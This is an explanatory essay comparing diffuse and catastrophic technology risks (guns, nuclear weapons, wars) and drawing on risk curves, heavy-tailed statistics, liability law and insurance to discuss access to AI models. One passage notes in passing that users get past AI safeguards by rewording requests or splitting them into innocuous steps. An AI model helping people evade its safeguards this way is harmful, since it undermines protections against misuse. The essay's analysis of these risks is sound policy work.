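# Many Small Harms or a Few Large Ones: How the Risk Profile of a Technology Should Shape Access to AI

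## What separates many small harms from a few large ones

Technologies differ in how their misuse causes harm, and firearms and nuclear weapons show the contrast most plainly. Firearms do their damage through many separate acts, each minor beside the yearly total. Decades can pass with almost no harm from nuclear weapons, but a single use could destroy a city. Governments have written very different rules for these two patterns, and they now face a similar choice about who should be able to use which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, given what some people would do with them.

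Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (2026) reports that 44,447 people died of gun-related injuries in the United States in 2024, including 27,593 by suicide and 15,364 by homicide. Few of the homicides happened in large shootings. The FBI counted 23 deaths in "active shooter incidents" that year, while the Gun Violence Archive, an online database of every incident with four or more gunshot victims, counted 510. Even the larger figure is about 3 percent of gun homicides, and both counts average roughly one death per incident. The toll is also fairly steady. Since 1968, yearly gun homicides have stayed between about 9,400 and 21,000 (the counts up to 1978 include deaths from explosives). The preliminary rate of gun deaths for 2025, given in USAFacts's *How many people die from gun-related injuries*, was about 12 per 100,000 people, compared with 12.8 in 2024.

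The only two nuclear attacks in war were on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Historians still disagree about how many people they killed. Alex Wellerstein, in an article reposted by the history site Bunk, finds that estimates for the two cities combined cluster around 110,000 and about 210,000 deaths. The higher figure equals a little under five years of American gun deaths at the 2024 rate. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that nine states still held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026.

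The effects of nuclear weapons in another war are far less certain than the number of gun deaths next year. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, cites one team's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die in a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion in one between Russia and the United States. Most of the danger comes from smoke that dims the sun for years and ruins harvests. Another team models much less soot and a milder outcome. The two teams' results differ vastly, and there has been no nuclear war in the past eighty years to check them against.

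A technology's *risk profile* is how often it causes harmful events and how bad each one is. American gun deaths are *diffuse harm*, made up of many separate events, each small. Nuclear weapons threaten *catastrophic harm*, which comes from a single event that is rare and very large.

Writers disagree about how large a harm must be to count as "catastrophic". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls risks catastrophic when they affect about 10 percent of the population or more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or 100 billion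 dollars of damage. The bombing of Hiroshima would fall below all of these thresholds, so a looser definition, covering single events that kill thousands or more, fits the history of weapons better.

Such thresholds can also mislead. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used measures the size of an outcome but not how many events produced it, so environmental harm and unemployment can reach the top level alongside weapons. At the 2024 rate, American gun deaths would pass a million in about 23 years, but they would still be diffuse harm.

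### How many people hold it, and how much one use can do

Arguments about dangerous technologies often conflate how many people have a capability with how much harm one use of it can do. Calling a technology "widely available" describes only how many people have it, while calling it "powerful" usually describes only the harm it can do. Bostrom distinguishes the two, arguing that a technology can endanger civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause, or if it makes extreme harm only moderately easy.

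Holding a capability means being able to use it, which takes more than knowing how it works. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on smaller wars and terrorism, argues that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limit. A group also needs materials, organisation and a desire for the result, and groups that depend on local support have reason not to want indiscriminate slaughter. Someone with a correct description of an atomic bomb but no fissile material therefore doesn't hold the capability to use one, whereas a gun owner does hold the capability to shoot someone, even though nearly all gun owners never will.

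Taken together, the two questions give four combinations.

| | Small harm per use | Large harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Many holders | Firearms | No clear historical case |
| Few holders | A specialised burglary tool | Nuclear weapons |

More people own firearms than any other weapon as deadly. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that civilians owned 857 million of them in 2017, up from 650 million in 2006, and that 393 million were in the United States. There are about 70,000 civilian guns for every nuclear warhead. Nine governments own the warheads, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one.

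The burglary tool shows that a technology can be scarce without being especially dangerous. Suppose a device opens one manufacturer's safes and only a few dozen people own it. Each use empties one safe, so nobody would propose a treaty to control it. If someone published plans that any hobbyist could follow, there would be many more thefts, but each would be the same size as before. The device would then belong with firearms in the table, and its harm would still be diffuse.

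There is no clear historical example of a capability that many people held and that could do enormous harm in one use. Fire perhaps comes closest, since anyone can start one and a fire in a dry, crowded city could once burn down most of it, but an arsonist could seldom count on it spreading that far. Bostrom's best-known example, an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, is hypothetical. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom attributes the absence of a civilisation-destroying invention more to luck than to wise policy, although he partly credits treaties with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine. Whether luck or policy explains it, the lack of a past example is weak evidence about future inventions.

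The answers to both questions lie on a scale, and a technology's position can change. Small quadcopter drones were first sold as toys and camera platforms. They had a great many owners, and any one flight did little harm beyond a nuisance or an injury. Then fighters in Iraq and Syria fitted them with grenades, and in Ukraine both armies came to use cheap drones as weapons in very large numbers. The hobby drone stayed common while the harm from one use rose. Meanwhile, the ability to strike a chosen person or vehicle from the air spread from a few well-equipped air forces to small units and armed groups. Which description is right depends on whether one is tracking the object or the capability, and for AI it is mostly the capability that matters.

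### Misuse, accident and gradual change

Technologies also do harm that nobody intends. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that its scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom, who recounts the episode, distinguishes such accidents from harms that involve no single damaging event. His example is greenhouse gas emissions, where a vast number of people, including drivers and farmers, each add very slightly to global warming and the combined effect is serious.

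The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI risks along similar lines into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development, while malfunctions include misleading advice. Systemic risks arise as the technology spreads through society, and include effects on employment and on people's ability to think for themselves. Rules about who may have a technology mainly affect malicious use, or *misuse*, in which people deliberately use the technology to harm others.

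The remedies differ too. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as one of seven dimensions on which AI risks vary. He lists identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users and better protection of models against theft as remedies for intentional harm, and accountability and the study of past failures as remedies for unintentional harm. Chin also distinguishes harms caused by a model's competence from those caused by its failures. A model that makes fewer mistakes should cause fewer accidents, but its reliability also makes it more useful to an attacker.

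The boundary is not always clear. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts one category for people who use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes through misuse, accident or a system acting against human goals. They concede that a model helping someone to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Gun deaths are also hard to classify. A suicide is deliberate, but the user and the victim are the same person, and 450 of the American gun deaths in 2024 were accidents. The 15,364 homicides, about a third of the total, are a better comparison for the misuse of AI against other people.

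### One AI model, several risk profiles

An AI *model* is a program that has learned from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units, and a procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs improve. The final connection strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that producing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

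The developer then chooses a *release condition*, which is how it makes the model available. It can keep the model for internal use, admit only users it has vetted, or offer a public service. In a public service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or their own software. ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access, is one such service. The developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can copy, run and alter a model with *open weights*.

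*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some train the model to refuse, and others are separate filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Even in a public service, users sometimes get round them by rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. Safeguards are weaker still on models with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that users can remove them more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it, and that the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

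Using an AI model does not necessarily give someone access to everything it can do. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, but if the safeguards on a hosted model work, only the developer's staff, customers the developer has approved and the few outsiders who can defeat the safeguards can use its most dangerous capabilities. Publishing the weights can make that small group very large without changing the model. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how such capabilities spread. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) contrasts the atomic bomb, a costly and centralised national project that a society either has completed or has not, with risky AI capabilities that spread gradually from major laboratories to far more people.

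Unlike a rifle, which has roughly one risk profile, a general-purpose model has several, because most of its abilities are *dual use* (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) and the possible harms differ enormously in scale. A model that can write a polite business letter can also write a fraudulent one, which may rob one person of some savings. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for intruders. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A successful biological attack might do much more harm than a single fraud.

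An average can hide this mixture. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, a category that runs from cheaper malware to biological weapons, a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. They gave false information 3.44. Yet they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming no new precautions, at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 13 percent for false information. The difference lies in the *tail*, the rare, very large events at the far end of a distribution of harms. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because they are averages of personal belief and their margins of error overlap. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe produced figures below 1 percent.

 

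Because one model has all these abilities, a single decision about its release covers all of them. Saeri and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a precaution at the level of the model, such as better security for the weights or a filter on outputs, can reduce many risks at once. But a rule strict enough for the most dangerous ability may also keep people from using the harmless ones. The developer of a public service can treat the abilities separately by leaving letter-writing open to everyone, filtering questions about pathogens and reserving advanced hacking tools for customers it has checked. A developer that releases the weights openly gives up most of this control. Unless the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, a person who downloads the model for help with ordinary programming also receives whatever the model can do for a weapons project.

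## Why equal expected harm can call for different rules

*Expected harm* is the number of attempts to misuse a technology, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success, usually over a year. Two technologies can have the same expected harm and opposite risk profiles. Suppose technology A causes 40,000 incidents a year, each killing one person. Technology B causes no harm in most years, but every year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone uses it to kill 40 million people. Each technology kills an average of 40,000 people a year. A's toll is close to that of guns in the United States, while B is more like a weapon that could start a nuclear war or a pandemic.

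If only expected harm mattered, a government would pay the same amount to eliminate many small harms as a few large ones with the same expected total. It could still have good reasons to write different rules for them, starting with differences in how much it could learn from experience with each.

### What fifty quiet years can teach

Technology A produces evidence every day. If the incidents are independent, the yearly total will usually fall within a few hundred of 40,000, because its standard deviation, a measure of ordinary fluctuation, is 200 (the square root of 40,000). A rule that prevented 5 percent of the deaths would save 2,000 people, ten times the standard deviation, so the drop would show within a year. Real totals also change for reasons unrelated to the rule, so researchers would compare places that adopted it with places that didn't. They could also study thousands of incidents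 to see which weapons people used and where they got them.

With technology B, the chance of a year without an event is 0.999, so the chance of 50 such years in a row is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent. If a regulator thinks the yearly chance of an event is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, 50 quiet years should lower the regulator's confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to 49, because such a run is only slightly more probable under the lower figure (99.5 percent against 95.1). Using the record alone, the regulator could not rule out a 1-in-1,000 chance at the usual 5 percent level of significance until about 3,000 quiet years had passed. An actual event would be far more informative, but it would kill 40 million people.

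The regulator of B has the same trouble judging its own rules. If a new rule halves the danger, the record before and after will most likely look the same. The regulator must rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, thefts of material, exercises and computer models. Experts can disagree about all of these for decades, as they have about the effects of nuclear war on the climate.

The history of wars shows how long it can take to detect a change in the risk of rare, large harms, even with a long record. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Up to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, but from 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated histories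 in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a spell at least as calm, so the "long peace" that many scholars take as a sign that the world changed after 1945 could be chance. The same constant-risk model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any century. The world may well have become safer, but by his estimate the calm would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

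### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

Safety regulators for chemical plants have long faced a similar problem, because a plant may run for decades without incident and then kill hundreds of its neighbours in an afternoon. Their simplest tool is a limit on *individual risk*, the yearly chance that any one person dies. This limit cannot distinguish A from B, because in a country of 340 million people, each technology gives the average resident a 1-in-8,500 chance of being killed by it in a given year. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggests a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and both technologies exceed it by the same small margin.

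Regulators distinguish them with a frequency-severity curve, or *F-N curve*. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. Technology A is a single high point at the left, with 40,000 events a year that each kill exactly one person. Technology B is a low, flat line at one event per thousand years, from one death to 40 million.

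A regulator can then draw a limit line across the chart, with a slope that depends on how strictly it wants to limit large accidents. If the slope is minus one, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths stays the same along the line. With a steeper slope of minus two, the same accident has to be a hundred times rarer, so the regulator tolerates fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, calls the first kind of line risk-neutral and the second risk-averse.

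The British criterion is a single point. HSE proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial installations "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In later advice to its inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE assumed that the point lay on a line with a slope of minus one, so accidents that kill 500 or more would have to be rarer than 1 in 50,000 a year.

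The Dutch line is steeper. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on hazardous sites, gives yearly frequencies of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with at least 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. In general, the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths should be no more than 0.001/N². For at least 50 deaths, this allows one accident in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. A later decree on the transport of dangerous goods (Staatsblad, 2013) uses frequencies ten times higher but keeps the same slope.

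Neither government treated these numbers as absolute limits. The Dutch decree sets a binding limit of one in a million per year on individual risk at places such as homes and schools, but for group risk it only requires the authority to compare the site with the line and justify its decision. In Britain, HSE advised its inspectors that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

The table compares A and B on several measures. Both limit lines were meant for a single industrial site, so the amount by which a whole technology exceeds them is meaningless, and only the comparison between A and B in each row matters. The last row uses a test for national risks from a Dutch committee on flood defences, described by TU Delft. The test adds three standard deviations to the expected deaths so that unpredictable risks score worse.

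| Yardstick | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Yearly risk to one person among 340 million | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 8,500 |
| Times over the British line, slope minus one | 4 million | 4 million |
| Times over the Dutch line, slope minus two | 40 million | 1.6 million billion |
| Expected deaths plus three standard deviations | 40,600 | 3.8 million |

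The two technologies are equally bad under the line with a slope of minus one. B is 40 million times worse under the Dutch line and about 94 times worse under the flood committee's test. This range suggests that "risk aversion" is too vague a principle to set policy by. Someone has to choose how much aversion to apply, and at catastrophic scales that choice affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation.

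Officials in both countries later moved away from the curves. HSE told its inspectors that recent research had questioned giving scale an explicit extra weight, and that expected deaths should guide their judgement instead. It has since withdrawn that advice. In the Netherlands, two advisory councils concluded that group risk was hard for officials to work with and for many people to understand, according to the environment ministry, Ministerie van VROM. Since January 2024 Dutch planners have worked mainly with maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials from a national network of safety specialists, explains that the curve had usually come up too late to change a building plan. The maps prompt planners to consider earlier how to protect people, such as by turning a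 building's exits away from the hazard.

### Heavy tails, and when the largest event dominates

A and B are deliberately extreme. Most real hazards produce events of many sizes, and the shape of the distribution determines how much the largest ones matter. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks have a *heavy tail*, in which events far larger than average are rare but keep occurring. Clauset calculates that if American heights had a tail like this and the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

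The usual model is a *power law*, in which the probability of an event with x deaths is proportional to x to the power of minus α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. According to *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), an α near 1.5 makes extreme events an expected part of a conflict, while an α near 3.5 makes them unlikely. On an F-N curve, a power law is a straight line with a slope of one minus α.

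In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch analysed 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, and the deadliest, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. They found an α of 2.38 for attacks with 12 or more deaths. The pattern held across weapons and across rich and poor countries. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) drew on 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2008 and described the pattern as largely stable over 40 years. For wars between states with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset estimates α at 1.53.

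These two values fall on either side of an α of 2, or a slope of minus one on the F-N curve, where each tenfold step up in scale adds the same number of expected deaths. With an α of 2.38, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer, so each step up adds fewer deaths to the long-run total than the step before. The New York attack, one of 9,101 in the data, accounts for about 7 percent of all the deaths, but the many smaller attacks account for most of the rest. With an α of 1.53, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer, so each step up adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the last, and the total depends mainly on the very largest wars.

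Below that boundary, the average of past events is a poor guide to the future. The median war in Clauset's data killed 7,900 combatants, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. A historian writing in 1938 would have calculated a much lower average than one writing in 1946. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite average, because it allows wars of any size. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb correct for this by limiting a war's deaths to the number of people alive. They still estimate that the true average is at least 1.5 times the recorded one. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they estimate that it is at least three times as high. The gap between the two figures shows how sensitive such estimates are, but both imply that simple averages of past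 deaths are too low.

Natural hazards behave similarly. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives values of α between about 1.5 and 1.8 for deaths in earthquakes, storms, wildfires and miscellaneous accidents.

If small and large attacks follow the same power law, regulators can use the thousands of small ones to estimate how often to expect large ones. Bombings that kill 12 or 20 people, for example, help an analyst estimate the chance of one that kills 2,000. The method fails when a different process produces the largest events. There is no long series of small nuclear attacks to extrapolate from, and analysts cannot use a record of shootings and car bombs to estimate how often someone will release an engineered virus. The method also cannot be applied to Technology B, because it has no small events.

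It can also be hard to tell at the start whether an event will be one of the large ones. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of battle deaths changes from one year of a war to the next. Overall, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. How long a war lasted explained little of the difference in deaths. A rule that stops some conflicts from escalating may therefore save more lives than one that stops the same number of small conflicts from starting.

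### Should a catastrophe count for more than its deaths?

So far the comparison has counted only deaths. The case for giving B extra weight starts with what else is lost when 40 million people die at once. After a typical A incident, an ambulance comes, a court hears the case, and neighbours can help the victim's family. Society can absorb these losses because they are independent and leave the rest of it intact. In a B event the losses are correlated, because the same attack kills patients, nurses, taxpayers and the officials who would have organised the recovery.

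There is evidence that large events do disproportionate damage. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch note that American share prices fell dramatically after the September 2001 attacks, whereas London's recovered the day after the July 2005 bombings, once it was clear that the bombings were less severe than many had feared. The September attacks also led to a huge reorganisation of the American security services. Clauset and colleagues argue that a war killing half a million people is probably worse than several smaller wars because its indirect effects reach further.

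Irreversibility is a separate reason for different rules. A government that tolerates too many A deaths this year can tighten the rules next year, but it can't undo a B event. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares precaution with buying an option. It can be worth giving something up now to avoid a step that nobody could reverse, because more information may arrive later. The economist Martin Weitzman went further in a 2009 paper on climate change, showing that if the tail of possible outcomes is heavy enough, and if welfare falls without limit as people approach destitution, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, since it would justify almost any sacrifice to shrink the tail. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024, applies a more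 moderate version of this argument to AI and recommends that analysts give more weight to worst-case outcomes.

The most direct objection is that every life has the same value, whether the person dies alone or among millions. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One prevents 1,000 deaths a year from A, and the other reduces expected deaths from B by 500 a year. If the government counts each B death as three A deaths, it will choose the second programme, and on average 500 more people will die each year than under the first. The families of people who die from A could reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less.

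William Nordhaus, another economist, replied to Weitzman that the infinite loss depends on special assumptions. It disappears if the tail is somewhat thinner or if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem would justify unlimited spending on each of the many risks that carry a tiny chance of ruin, which no society could afford.

Precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose B were a branch of biology that also produced vaccines. A ban that prevented 40,000 expected deaths from misuse but delayed treatments that would have saved 60,000 people would do more harm than good. Sunstein himself argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. HSE reports a similar complaint that rules built on worst cases can systematically overstate risks and impose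 disproportionate costs. It also criticises pure cost-benefit analysis for setting no upper limit on risk.

Much of this dispute goes away if the indirect harms are counted openly. If a B event would also wreck a country's economy and government, the expected harm of B is greater than that of A, and an analyst can add the difference without valuing anyone's life more highly. This is better than a general multiplier because people can check the estimate. There is still some reason to give B extra weight, since nobody knows how to estimate the harm from the collapse of a state or the loss of all future generations. But the argument for different rules doesn't depend on that extra weight. Even someone who counts every death equally has to decide who will act before the harm occurs, and whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make them act.

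### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A government can control a dangerous activity by making people pay for the harm they cause (liability) or by telling them beforehand what they must do (regulation). Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which works better. Liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do. It is weaker when those who cause the harm could not pay for all of it, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth consideration is the administrative cost of each system.

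Shavell was writing about accidents. Liability does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to kill people is seldom deterred by the prospect of paying damages. It can still influence the companies that make or supply the technology, which have something to lose and can often make misuse harder. Whether victims can sue them is a political choice. American gun makers, for instance, have federal immunity from most such suits.

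One consideration is whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk. With A, both have good information. A shopkeeper may notice that a customer is behaving strangely, which no central office could see, while the authorities have statistics on 40,000 deaths. With B, neither has experience to draw on, and which one knows more depends on the technology. A government knows more than a private laboratory about terrorist plots and weapons design, but an AI developer probably knows more than any ministry about what its newest model can do. This consideration alone would therefore favour liability for some B technologies. It could also favour requiring developers to share what they know.

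A and B differ most in whether the injurer can pay. According to HSE, British officials in 2008 valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. Many people could not pay that, but a company or its insurer could. At the same value, the 40 million deaths in a B event come to £66 trillion, which no company could pay. A firm with assets of £100 billion would lose everything at about 61,000 deaths, and the remaining 39.9 million would cost it nothing more. B's expected harm is £66 billion a year, but the firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing £100 billion, so its own expected loss is only £100 million a year. A firm that cared only about money would spend up to £100 million a year on prevention, when up to £66 billion would be worthwhile for society. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*, because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect.

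*Whether anyone will sue.* A shooting usually has a known victim and often a known culprit, but other diffuse harms are harder to pursue. Someone who loses £200 to fraud has little reason to hire a lawyer, and may never find out who was responsible or which tools they used. Kolt argues that organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of the diffuse harms they cause, and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. After a B event, the losses would be large enough to sue over, but many potential claimants would be dead, and investigators might be unable to trace the pathogen or software to its source.

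Regulation costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts act only after harm. Liability therefore looks cheap for B, since the courts would have no B cases in 999 years out of 1,000, but the saving is worth little if the threat of a suit does not change anyone's behaviour. Regulation is more practical for a B technology that few people hold, because inspecting a dozen laboratories is much cheaper than inspecting millions of homes.

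For A, liability can control much of the risk when the defendant is solvent and the victim has enough at stake to sue. For B, the injurer's inability to pay is a nearly decisive reason not to rely on liability, so the main safeguards have to come before the event. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or can't pay, so each can partly make up for the other's weakness.

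### What nuclear power did about damage nobody could pay for

Nuclear power is the best historical test of these ideas, although it concerns accidents. In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover losses that large. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest.

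Congress later shifted most of the cost to the industry. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do. In 2024, Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

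The cap is a subsidy, as critics say, because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. But removing it would change less than it seems. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, and before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 it required the plant's owner, TEPCO, to hold financial security of 120 billion yen. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO could not have paid it alone, so the state had to finance the payments. The government created a fund to keep TEPCO going and took a controlling stake in the company.

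With or without a cap, the public bears the largest losses. The American system is good at making sure victims of a moderate accident get paid. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about 71 million dollars, well within the first layer of cover. The shared second layer also gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. For accidents beyond 16 billion dollars, the United States depends on licensing and inspection, as Shavell's analysis would suggest.

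### Liability and insurance for AI

Several proposals would apply these lessons to AI. Cristian Trout's is the closest to the nuclear model. In a 2024 paper, Trout argued that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and should have to insure against them. Strict liability means victims do not have to prove carelessness. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

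In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy for firms that can't pay. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent. This would be hard to apply to technology B. If an incident killed one person and revealed that the firm had been running B's 1-in-1,000 risk for a year, the punitive award would have to be £66 billion, which is 40,000 times the £1.65 million in ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened, and judges have no better evidence about that than regulators do.

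Lawmakers have mostly dealt with harms that resemble A. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their loss, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims can claim for injuries from a defective system without showing that the maker was negligent. The old law let member states cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, and the revised directive removes that option. In September 2025, US Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. None of these measures would ensure that a developer could pay for the harm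 from a B event.

Insurance has the same limit. Insurers can cover A because thousands of independent claims add up to a predictable total each year. To cover B in full, they would need £66 trillion in reserve from the first day. Private insurers therefore cap their payouts, so they have no financial interest in preventing losses above the cap. Some are reluctant to offer even capped cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Compulsory insurance would probably help compensate victims of fraud, faulty advice and moderate cyberattacks. For a capability that could kill millions, it could support rules on who may use the capability, but not replace them.

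## Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Expected harm depends on how many people try to misuse a technology and how often they succeed, so a hundred thousand amateurs who almost never succeed can add as much to the total as one well-funded laboratory. Access rules still have to distinguish between them, because a hostile government may be able to build its own version of a tool that is kept from amateurs, and spying on a few hostile organisations does little to stop an amateur nobody has heard of.

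### How small chances add up

Suppose N people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has the same small chance, p, of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1 percent with 1,000 capable people and about 63 percent with a million. When this chance is small, it is almost exactly N times p, so doubling the number of capable people roughly doubles it.

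*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to an engineered plague that could end civilisation. If 180,000 people with advanced knowledge of genetics could each make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If the project also cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and that figure would rise to 251 years. But if one of those 2,755 had a 15 percent yearly chance, it would fall to 4.2 years, because that one person would add about as much danger as 160,000 people at one in a million each.

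Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, reached a similarly bleak result with a two-parameter model. One parameter represents how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is, and the other represents the psychology of its people and society. He set the first using publication data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Even on optimistic assumptions about psychology, the model gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries. Sotos suggests the same process could explain why we see no sign of civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy.

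These results depend almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured. If it were one in a billion, the same 180,000 people would give a median of about 3,900 years. Recent history also counts against the higher figure. Had 180,000 people been capable for the past 20 years, at one in a million each, we should have expected 3.6 such plagues, and the chance of seeing none would have been under 3 percent. Either far fewer people were capable or they were much less likely to act. (The inference is weaker for a plague that would have left nobody to notice it.)

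Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the risk of a less extreme event, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. He put the number of people who could currently make the necessary virus at about 89,000, and the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year. He then supposed that AI gave another 10 percent of science graduates the laboratory skills and also helped attackers plan. Without new precautions, the number of capable people would rise to about 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1 percent.

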